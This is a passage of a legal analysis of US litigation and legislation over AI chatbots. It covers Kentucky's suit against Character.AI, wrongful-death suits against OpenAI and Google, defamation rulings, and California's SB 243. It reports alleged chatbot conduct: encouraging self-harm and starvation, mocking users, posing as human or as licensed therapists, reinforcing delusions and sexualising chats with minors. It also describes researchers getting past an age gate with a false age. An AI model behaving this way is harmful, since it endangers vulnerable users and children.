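Kentucky also has to prove different things from Garcia, who needed to show that the chatbot had caused her son's death. Kentucky's main claim is that the company misled consumers about safety through statements that were material and likely to mislead a reasonable person. A jury could agree without deciding why any child died. Proof of harm would still matter for Kentucky's related claim of unfair practices, because the state alleges that those practices caused injuries consumers could not reasonably avoid.

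### The claims and the remedies

Kentucky made five claims, all under state law:

| Claim | What Kentucky alleges |
|---|---|
| Unfair and deceptive practices (Kentucky Consumer Protection Act) | The company presented the app as safe for children although it knew of harmful chats. |
| Unfair use of children's data (same Act) | The company drew personal information out of children and used it to train its model and earn subscription fees. |
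| Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act | The company processes children's data without verified parental consent. |
| State privacy statutes and constitution | The company kept children's chat logs and health-related statements without parental consent or adequate security. |
| Unjust enrichment | The company and its founders profited from Kentucky users' data and fees. |

Kentucky's lawyers called Character.AI a defective product but did not make a product liability claim, so they do not need a court to decide whether an app is a product. Their deception claim also avoids much of the free-speech dispute in Garcia's case because it concerns what the company told the public about the app, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The company would have a stronger free-speech defence against a court order that changed what its characters could write.

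Kentucky's lawyers, like Garcia's, tried to rule out a Section 230 defence in advance by arguing that the model's replies are the company's own content. They also disclaimed any federal claim, apparently to keep the case in state court. A defendant can often move a case to federal court if the plaintiff's claims arise under federal law, but not merely by raising a federal defence such as Section 230.

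Some of the safety statements that Kentucky cites are probably too vague to be proved false. In October 2025, for example, the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company needed to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet". The company's promises not to allow pornographic content or content that glorified self-harm are more useful to Kentucky, because a jury could compare them with what the characters wrote. Shazeer's January 2023 prediction that the service would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed" was an opinion, but it suggests he expected vulnerable people to use the app.

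The claim under the Data Protection Act has a narrower problem. The law took effect only a week before Kentucky sued, and the provision Kentucky relies on protects data from "known" children under 13. Character.AI's minimum age was 13, so the company could argue that it did not knowingly have users that young. But Kentucky alleges that the company tracked usage by age group, including children under 13. If the company's records confirm this, that defense would be hard to maintain.

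Kentucky wants the defendants to give up their profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,000 for each wilful breach of the consumer law. It also wants a permanent injunction, with penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of it. The injunction may matter more than the money. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chat when Kentucky sued, but Coleman's lawyers argued that the company could reverse its voluntary measures at any time.

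### What the October version revealed

Kentucky's lawyers blacked out much of their evidence in January. In a motion filed with the complaint, they said that state law limits what the attorney general can disclose from an investigation and that they had signed a confidentiality agreement with Character Technologies. They took no position on whether the passages should stay secret.

Coleman filed an unredacted version of the complaint on 7 October 2026, Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The complaint quotes chats that Kentucky dates to 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and gave them dangerous advice about losing weight. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-harm.

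These quotations are good evidence that the characters sometimes wrote such messages after the company had introduced its crisis pop-up and its teen model. Kentucky concludes more broadly that Character.AI "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation", but a few examples cannot show how often this happened. According to Horwitz, the circumstances of the chats are unclear, and Kentucky did not give the age of every user, although it alleged that at least some were children.

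The strongest evidence of what the company knew is an email that a user sent to its help centre in March 2025. The user reported that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to kill themselves. The help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into the report. In January, Kentucky had redacted the details of the user's report but left the reply visible. The exchange shows that the company received the complaint, but not whether an employee read it or what happened next. Kentucky also cites a complaint that a minor submitted in June 2025.

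Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's request for comment. It had earlier told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users", a statement that Kentucky's lawyers called deceptive.

### The evidence on age checks and filters

Horwitz reported no new internal evidence about how the company designed its age checks. In the January version, the Kentucky Attorney General relied mainly on public sources for this part of the case. His lawyers noted that until late 2025 the company had accepted whatever date of birth a user entered. They alleged, on information and belief, that children could still get around the newer checks.

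Their best support was the *60 Minutes* broadcast of 7 December 2025. After Character.AI had announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, researchers working with the programme logged in with a false age, clicked past a message offering help with suicidal thoughts, and kept chatting. This came closer to testing the ban than most evidence did. But the ban did not fully apply until 25 November, and Kentucky's lawyers did not say when the researchers logged in.

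The programme also reported that Juliana Peralta, the 13-year-old whose parents sued in Colorado, told chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself. Her parents' lawyers had said only that she did so several times. If the count is right, the company had many chances to detect the danger with even a simple filter.

A filter can also detect a problem without stopping it. Kentucky cites a November 2024 investigation in which a reporter used an account that listed the user's age as 16 to talk to a chatbot that promoted anorexia. The app displayed a warning only after the chatbot had given harmful advice, and the conversation continued.

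### The account figures

Character.AI's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes a later notice from state attorneys general citing Kentucky's complaint. Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) puts the total at more than 21 million, with more than 2.1 million registered to minors.

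About one in ten US accounts therefore had a declared age under 18. This is close to the company's earlier statement that fewer than 10% of its monthly users said they were minors, although that figure counted active users, not accounts. The records are strong evidence that the company knew it had many young users, because the users had told it their ages.

Kentucky's lawyers also argued that a Kentucky court had jurisdiction over the company because the accounts in its national data must include some from Kentucky. Coleman estimated that "tens of thousands" of Kentuckians actively used the service, including thousands under 18, according to WKMS (2026), a Kentucky public radio station.

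The number of accounts could also affect the penalty, depending on what a court counts as one violation. Kentucky has about 1.35% of the US population. If it had the same share of the accounts registered to minors, there would be about 28,000 of them:

2,100,000 × 0.0135 ≈ 28,000

At $2,000 each, the penalty would be about $56 million. If the court instead counted each misleading public statement once, the total might be tens of thousands of dollars.

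### Google's part in the case

Kentucky did not sue Google, but it used Google's past caution as evidence against the founders. It alleged that Google had refused to release the founders' chatbots because they were unsafe, and that the founders released a similar one anyway. Garcia had used similar evidence against Google itself.

Part of that account has its dates in the wrong order. Kentucky's lawyers allege that Google decided not to release LaMDA after one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed in June 2022 that the model was sentient. They say the founders left Google despite knowing of the resulting concerns. But the founders had left in November 2021, according to Garcia's lawyers, and Kentucky's own complaint dates their company to 2021. A better argument is that they could have known about the controversy before they launched Character.AI in September 2022.

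The complaint also overstates what Shazeer said. Kentucky alleges he publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". In the April 2023 interview that Kentucky's lawyers quote, he said large companies had "concerns around launching products that can say anything" and weighed the risk against the possible gain. His remarks on a January 2023 podcast are probably more damaging. He compared the work to alchemy and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want".

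A Google spokesman told Horwitz that the company had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Kentucky's case does not depend on disproving this.

### Other states, and chatbots that posed as doctors

Several other states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The investigation identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law, which are not court findings. Illinois described the results in October 2026, when its attorney general and 39 others filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy.

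The states' concerns included characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A state may find it easier than a family to sue over these characters. Judge Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held real licences. Under Kentucky's theory, the state would need to show only that the characters' claims were likely to mislead a reasonable person.

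Character.AI's best defense is its disclaimers. In December 2024 it said it would strengthen the notice telling users not to rely on characters with "therapist" or "doctor" in their names for professional advice, but it did not ban those characters. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable user, or a reasonable teenager, would believe the notice or a character that contradicted it.

Texas raised the same issue before Kentucky sued. According to an August 2025 TechCrunch headline cited in Kentucky's complaint, the Texas attorney general had accused Meta and Character.AI of misleading children with mental-health claims. Texas had evidently not sued Character.AI over this by January 2026, since Kentucky's case was the first by a state.

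In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand better safeguards. They asked for protections against sycophancy and delusional replies, Bloomberg Government reported. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the recipients.

Lawyers expected Kentucky's suit to encourage others. Joanna Forster, a partner at Crowell & Moring, predicted "a kind of crescendo effect" in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) explained how other states could reuse Kentucky's legal theories. Motley Rice, the outside law firm that signed Kentucky's complaint, had already worked on opioid and social media cases. Forster's prediction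 proved right for the industry when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

Kentucky's case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Oberoi wrote that it was unclear when the case would end. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy three days later. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, but states can generally continue enforcing their consumer-protection laws. Kentucky could therefore still seek an injunction and a ruling on penalties, but it would have to collect any money from the company through the bankruptcy court. The pause does not usually protect a company's founders, so Kentucky could also continue its claims against Shazeer and De Freitas.

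## Chatbot liability in the courts after the settlement

When Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, other families were already suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over similar deaths. Those cases, and newer ones over Google's chatbot Gemini, now give courts their best chance to answer the questions Judge Conway left open. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled, in a suit over a user's death, on whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech. Conway's May 2025 order is still the fullest ruling on these questions.

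### The families' suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California student who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

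Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are the stronger part of that defence, because they make it harder to show that he would have lived if he had not used ChatGPT. The referrals suggest that OpenAI's safeguards worked as designed, but Raine's parents can reply that a system that detected danger 100 times should have done more than recommend help and continue the conversation.

On 3 February 2026, a California judge grouped Raine's case with eleven others in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). This procedure, called coordination, puts similar suits from different counties before one judge, who can decide the legal questions they share. The title is only a name for the group and does not mean that the court considers ChatGPT a product.

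Most of the people in these cases were adults. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers who asked for coordination described eight of the suits, including five over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The family of a 48-year-old cannot rely on a missing age check, the clearest design defect in Garcia's case. The plaintiffs instead allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Those allegations are mainly about what ChatGPT wrote, so a free-speech defence threatens them more than it threatened Garcia's claims about age checks and parental controls.

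A related case is proceeding in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Emily Lyons, the administrator of his estate, sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design fed his delusions. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to pause or dismiss the suit because a similar one was pending in state court. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, Courthouse News reported. The state case concerns Adams's death, while Lyons's concerns Soelberg's suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

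Seeborg's five-page ruling was about which court should hear the claims, so Conway's reasoning had no bearing on it. As a result, a state judge and a federal judge may now reach different conclusions about the same man's chats.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represented Garcia, announced three more lawsuits in San Francisco on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

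### How an assistant differs from a companion

Character.AI offered characters for company and role-play, so Garcia could argue that emotional attachment was part of what the company sold. OpenAI can say that it built a general tool, which some people came to use as a confidant. According to the Media Law Resource Center's *AI and Online Child Safety Dominate Agenda at San Francisco Digital Conference*, Mashable reporter Rebecca Ruiz said teenagers' conversations with chatbots often begin with homework and drift to other subjects, sometimes with tragic results.

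This drift may help the Raines. Under the test they rely on, a jury would compare ChatGPT's behaviour with what an ordinary customer expects, and few parents expect a homework tool to discuss suicide plans with their child. A parent who knowingly allowed romantic role-play would find it harder to claim surprise.

Many courts also judge a design by weighing its dangers against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative, a test that favors general assistants like ChatGPT over companion chatbots like Character.AI's. Garcia's lawyers could propose an adults-only service, and Character.AI later came close to creating one. The same change to ChatGPT would shut out far more teenagers. Families suing OpenAI will probably do better with narrower proposals, such as having ChatGPT end the conversation or alert a parent when a child describes a suicide plan.

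OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it could not foresee emotional use, because it has estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent or excessive attachment. That estimate is strong evidence of what the company knew, at least in cases about deaths that occurred after the estimate.

Neither type of service has an obvious advantage on free speech. People use ChatGPT to learn about politics, medicine and law, so a ruling that its output is not speech would affect many more people than lonely teenagers. But role-play resembles fiction, which the First Amendment also protects. The law professor Eugene Volokh told the same conference that chatbot messages should largely receive the same protection as controversial music.

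Section 230 is a weaker defence for an assistant such as ChatGPT than for Character.AI, which could have pointed to the user who created the Daenerys character. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, the user is the only other person who contributes content.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on 1 June 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that the company launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings, and that the chatbot led to mass shootings, self-harm and addiction. He wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration*.

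Tech Justice Law's *June 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) reported that Florida's claims include negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public health. Because of the product liability claim, Florida needs a court to treat a chatbot as a product, unlike Kentucky in its suit against Character.AI. A decision by Florida's higher courts would matter more than Conway's, because a federal judge applying Florida law has to follow the state supreme court's reading of it.

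Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, representing Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states had filed separately but used the same lawyers and large identical passages. Many of the allegations resemble claims the states had recently settled with Meta. Because the complaints share so much text, a ruling in one state will give both sides arguments for the other seven, though the courts could still disagree because they apply different state laws. All these cases are at an early stage.

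### Google as the maker of Gemini

Google said in Garcia's case that it had never designed or managed the Character.AI app, a defense it cannot use for Gemini. The family of a Florida man named Gavalas sued over Gemini in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* called the case apparently the first wrongful death suit over that chatbot. Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025, and his family says its tone changed after he began using Gemini Live, a voice feature.

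By early November 2026, Google also faced a suit alleging that Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan how to kill herself, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). The girl was about the age of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta. Her case raises the questions about design and causation that the January settlement left unanswered, but not the dispute over whether Google had supplied a component, because Gemini is a general assistant that Google built and ran itself.

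### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 may produce the first ruling on this question since Conway's. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI told the federal court in Florida that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a motion the next month, it argued that ChatGPT was not a product and that a chatbot was not liable when someone used factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment did not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

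The judge could agree with Conway and still dismiss the product claims. Conway had allowed such claims over defects in an app but not over the ideas it expressed. If the gunman used accurate answers to factual questions, the harm came from information, which falls under her exclusion for ideas. The families would have a stronger argument if they described a missing safeguard, such as a system that stops answering when a user's questions together suggest a plan for violence.

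The law is also unsettled outside Florida. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to the same law journal article that described Raine's claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, says Conway's order confirms that courts are extending the design-focused approach from social media to AI. However, the order is a single trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case, which is weak evidence of a trend.

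### Defamation and the speech question

Garcia's lawyers argued that a model's output was not speech. People who sue over a chatbot's false statements have to argue almost the opposite, that the company published what the chatbot said.

On 19 May 2025, the day before Conway signed her order, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in one of these cases, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely described Walters, a radio host, as an embezzler. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) reports that Judge Tracie Cason found that the text had no defamatory meaning, that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters could recover no damages. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains that she relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings, which meant that no reasonable reader would take its output as fact.

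Character.AI's disclaimers would have been less useful in Garcia's case than in a defamation case. A false accusation causes harm when people believe it, but the Daenerys character's messages could have harmed Sewell even if he knew that a language model had written them.

On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams was more receptive to a defamation claim, allowing conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with his suit against Google. Starbuck alleged that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, had spread false accusations of sexual assault against him and offered arguments for his execution. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Adams thought the case might eventually raise "novel issues" but decided this stage under ordinary defamation precedents. She therefore did not need to follow or distinguish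 Conway's order.

Starbuck also claimed that Google had deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and said he had learned this from the chatbot. He uses this claim to argue "actual malice", which means that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were true. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the theory, which Adams called "sensational" but declined to reject before the parties had gathered evidence. The theory is technically weak because a model's account of its own training can be false, just as the Character.AI characters' claims to be human were.

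The courts in the two defamation cases did not say that chatbot output is protected speech. But the actual-malice rule comes from the First Amendment, and Dobson Santiago argues that a court applying it has in effect accepted that the output can defame someone. It would be awkward for courts to treat a chatbot's words as speech in defamation cases but not in wrongful-death cases.

Dobson Santiago proposes that courts ask whether the text meant something to its reader, and that they treat claims about a system's functional design as outside the First Amendment. Dobson Santiago concedes that this line is hardest to apply to chatbots. If a company builds a system to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate language, the defect is what the system writes to him. The proposal would protect Garcia's claim about age checks, but it would not settle how courts should treat the final messages.

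### Section 230

Section 230 has so far mattered less in chatbot cases than lawyers expected. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found in April 2026 that courts had mostly decided the cases under ordinary negligence, product liability and defamation law, without ruling on Section 230. Plaintiffs have been careful to sue over what the company designed rather than what other people wrote.

Courts have started to consider generative AI in other settings. In *Bouck*, a case involving AI-generated advertising, a court allowed claims to continue on the theory that a social media platform's AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this was an early-stage decision that binds no other court. By July, judges were growing more reluctant to apply Section 230 to such claims at the motion-to-dismiss stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's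 *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

A court in Munich went further under German law. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims and held that the summaries were Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Garcia's lawyers made a similar argument about Character.AI's replies. The Munich ruling has no authority in the United States, where no court seems to have decided whether Section 230 protects a company whose chatbot allegedly contributed to a suicide.

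### What happened when social media cases reached juries

The lawsuits over social media design are further along. In these cases, young people allege that companies deliberately made their apps addictive, and juries have now heard some of the claims. More than 3,300 such suits were pending in California state court in June 2026, with another 2,600 in federal court there, according to Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026), which reported these results:

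| Case | Result | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *K.G.M.*, California | Jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 | Meta $4.2 million; Google $1.8 million |
| New Mexico's suit against Meta | Jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of its apps | $375 million |
| Kentucky school district | Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled before trial | $27 million combined |
| *R.K.C.*, California | YouTube settled in June 2026 | Confidential |

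R.K.C., a 16-year-old boy from Florida, said he had started using social media at about eight and had developed depression and anxiety. YouTube settled about a month before his trial, leaving Meta, TikTok and Snap as defendants. His lawyers said YouTube's decision to avoid a jury "speaks for itself" (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). But companies sometimes settle cases they expect to win, so the decision is weaker evidence against YouTube than the lawyers suggest.

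The K.G.M. verdict rested on negligence. The court was unwilling to extend California's product liability law to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Whether an app is a product, a question that took up much of Conway's order, may therefore matter less, because a family that can prove negligence can win damages even if no court calls the app a product.

New Mexico's verdict is a better guide than K.G.M.'s to Kentucky's case against Character.AI, because both states accused a company of misleading the public about safety. It was also more than 60 times the K.G.M. award. Meta said in July that other states' demands would total more than $1.4 trillion (Ars Technica, *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*, 2026). It settled with state attorneys general in August.

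Courts have largely rejected the companies' main legal defences in these cases. On 9 June, the K.G.M. trial judge rejected their arguments that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the verdict. On 10 August, a federal appeals court panel ruled 3–0 against Meta and TikTok's claim of Section 230 immunity. Massachusetts's highest court also held that Section 230 did not bar claims over Instagram's design, although many courts disagree, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

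Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* warns that chatbot cases could come out differently from the social media cases. A chatbot company seems to have a weaker Section 230 defense than Meta, because its own model writes the messages, but it may have a stronger free speech defense. Many of the families' complaints about chatbots concern particular messages, whereas a plaintiff suing over social media can describe an endless feed or late-night notifications without mentioning any post.

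The K.G.M. verdict also shows that a jury can find an app's design responsible for psychological harm even when a young person's distress has many possible causes. It only partly supports families like Garcia's, because K.G.M.'s case did not involve a death, so her lawyers did not have to overcome the traditional rule on suicide.

Such trials can be painful for the plaintiffs. Before the next round of trials in California, the social media companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. The Character.AI families avoided that kind of public scrutiny by settling.

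### Whether the settlement changed anything

On one reading, the January settlement proved that these claims have value and will push companies towards safer designs. Google had denied any role in Character.AI and could afford to keep fighting, yet it settled with every family. That probably encouraged other plaintiffs' lawyers.

The timing does not support a larger claim about the settlement's influence. At least five of the coordinated suits against OpenAI have 2025 case numbers, so they predate the settlement. Character.AI had also barred teenagers from open-ended chat before it settled. Because the settlement amount is secret, the public verdicts against Meta and Google give other companies a much clearer signal.

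Insurers may matter more. In July 2026, Claims Journal ran an article headlined *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. An exclusion removes a type of loss from a policy's coverage. A chatbot company without coverage would have to pay claims itself, which would give it a stronger reason to prevent them. But if a small company has neither insurance nor much money, an injured family may win a judgment and collect little.

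The other reading is that the settlement delayed a legal answer on chatbot liability, and the evidence so far fits this better. Garcia's case was already well advanced, and an appeal after trial could have produced the first appellate ruling on whether a chatbot's words are speech. Instead, families and states are arguing the same points in courts across the country, mostly from the beginning. The Florida State University suits could produce the next answer, because the judge can rule on OpenAI's motions before trial.

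## Megan Garcia's public campaign and the laws on companion chatbots

Megan Garcia has been asking lawmakers to write new rules for chatbots while courts work out how existing law applies to them. California and several other states have done so. Congress has considered a number of bills but does not appear to have passed any as of early December 2026.

### From interviews to the Senate

Garcia began speaking publicly in October 2024, telling CBS News about her son's death the week she sued. In 2025 she backed SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots. On 16 September that year she testified to a US Senate subcommittee, alongside the Texas mother A.F. and Matthew Raine, whose son Adam had used ChatGPT. The official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), shows that the companies sent no one, though the chair, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, said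 he had invited them. A.F. told the senators that learning about Garcia had given her the courage to sue.

Garcia's spoken testimony was mostly about Sewell and ended with a general plea to act. Her specific requests were in her written statement, where Garcia asked Congress to:

- protect the state product liability and consumer laws that people use to sue AI companies;
- forbid chatbots from engaging children with "romantic or sensual" messages;
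- require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols;
- stop companies from citing trade secrets to keep parents from their children's data;
- make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI;
- keep investigating the industry.

Garcia said that companion chatbot technology "in its current form" was not safe for children, according to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, but she did not ask Congress to keep children off it altogether. She also told the senators that she describes the danger to every paediatrician and therapist she meets so that they can start asking patients about chatbots.

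In late October 2025, Garcia spoke at a news conference for the GUARD Act, a federal bill to restrict chatbots for minors, as Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide* reported. She does not appear to have explained publicly why she settled her lawsuit the following January. Duffy quoted a joint statement by Character.AI and the families' law firm, but nothing from Garcia.

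Garcia kept lobbying after the settlement. In April 2026 she signed a letter from more than 400 parents and watched a Senate committee vote on the GUARD Act, according to Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the letter asked the leaders of two Senate committees for tough protections.

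### What California's SB 243 requires

California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight*. The law came too late for the five settled cases, which concerned earlier conversations.

The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It applies to anyone who offers such a service to a user in California, wherever the company is based. It exempts three kinds of bot:

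- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help;
- video-game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex;
- voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke an emotional response.

ChatGPT probably does not fit the first exemption, because people use it for much more than work. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies with general-purpose chatbots may remain unsure whether the law covers them.

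Some of the duties protect everyone, while others apply only to users whom the company knows are minors. Sewell's case shows how far they reach:

| Duty | Who is protected | How it might have applied to Sewell |
|---|---|---|
| Give a clear notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled | All users | The small line of type on his screen might not have been clear enough. |
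| Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | All users | It should have caught his direct statements, though probably not his last exchange. |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users | The warning appears in the service itself, so parents who never opened the app could miss it. |
| Remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Known minors | It would have mattered only in long sessions. |
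| Take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images, or messages directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct | Known minors | Much of his written role-play would probably have fallen outside it. |

The largest gap between the law and Garcia's requests is in the limit on sexual content, which refers to images, while her lawsuit was about text. A follow-up bill, SB 300, would remove that reference and require companies to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

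From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols for responding to suicidal users and give the number of crisis referrals they issued, which will not show whether anyone got help.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 may sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family can recover the minimum without proving how much the injury cost, but must still prove that the violation caused it. The law leaves companies' other legal duties in place, so a Californian family can still bring negligence and product liability claims like Garcia's.

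Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. One would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. *Companion chatbots*, a later analysis by the Legislature, says that amendments in the Assembly, the lower house, "significantly narrow" the bill. The amendments removed the audits and added exemptions. The Assembly then passed the bill 59–1.

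### Laws in other states

Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington considered chatbot bills in 2026 that were largely modelled on California's SB 243, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Oregon's and Washington's laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 243, they focus on telling users that the chatbot is not human, responding to suicidal messages and giving minors extra protection.

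Consumer advocates consider California's model friendly to the industry. NPR found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some of the laws passed in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. A law written for companion apps could therefore cover Character.AI but not the general assistants that far more teenagers use.

Google helped draft these bills, which puts it at odds with a family it settled with. Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana died in 2023, approached Colorado lawmakers about making chatbots safer for minors. She told NPR that police analysis of Juliana's phone showed the characters introducing sexual content, and that her daughter at first asked them to stop.

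### The federal bills

The U.S. Senate's GUARD Act (*Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026) goes much further than SB 243. It would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require companions to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

The bill would also make it a crime for a company to knowingly or recklessly offer minors a chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's press release, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. Written sexual role-play would count, since the crime includes describing or simulating such conduct. Prosecuting a company over an ambiguous message like the Daenerys character's last reply would be harder, because the government would have to prove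 that the chatbot was inducing suicide.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and two House members introduced a companion bill the same day, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The Senate bill has been eligible for a full Senate vote since May, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI companies over harm caused by their systems. Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, announced the bill at the September 2025 hearing and introduced it with Hawley later that month. It would treat AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute in the chatbot cases over whether chatbots are products. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, argued that giving victims "a day in court" was the quickest way to change companies' behaviour. There is no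 sign that the bill has become law.

Other child-safety measures have moved ahead of both bills. In June 2026 the House passed a package by a wide margin, but disagreements with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called the package "toothless" and that a Senate committee advanced four alternatives, some dealing with chatbots.

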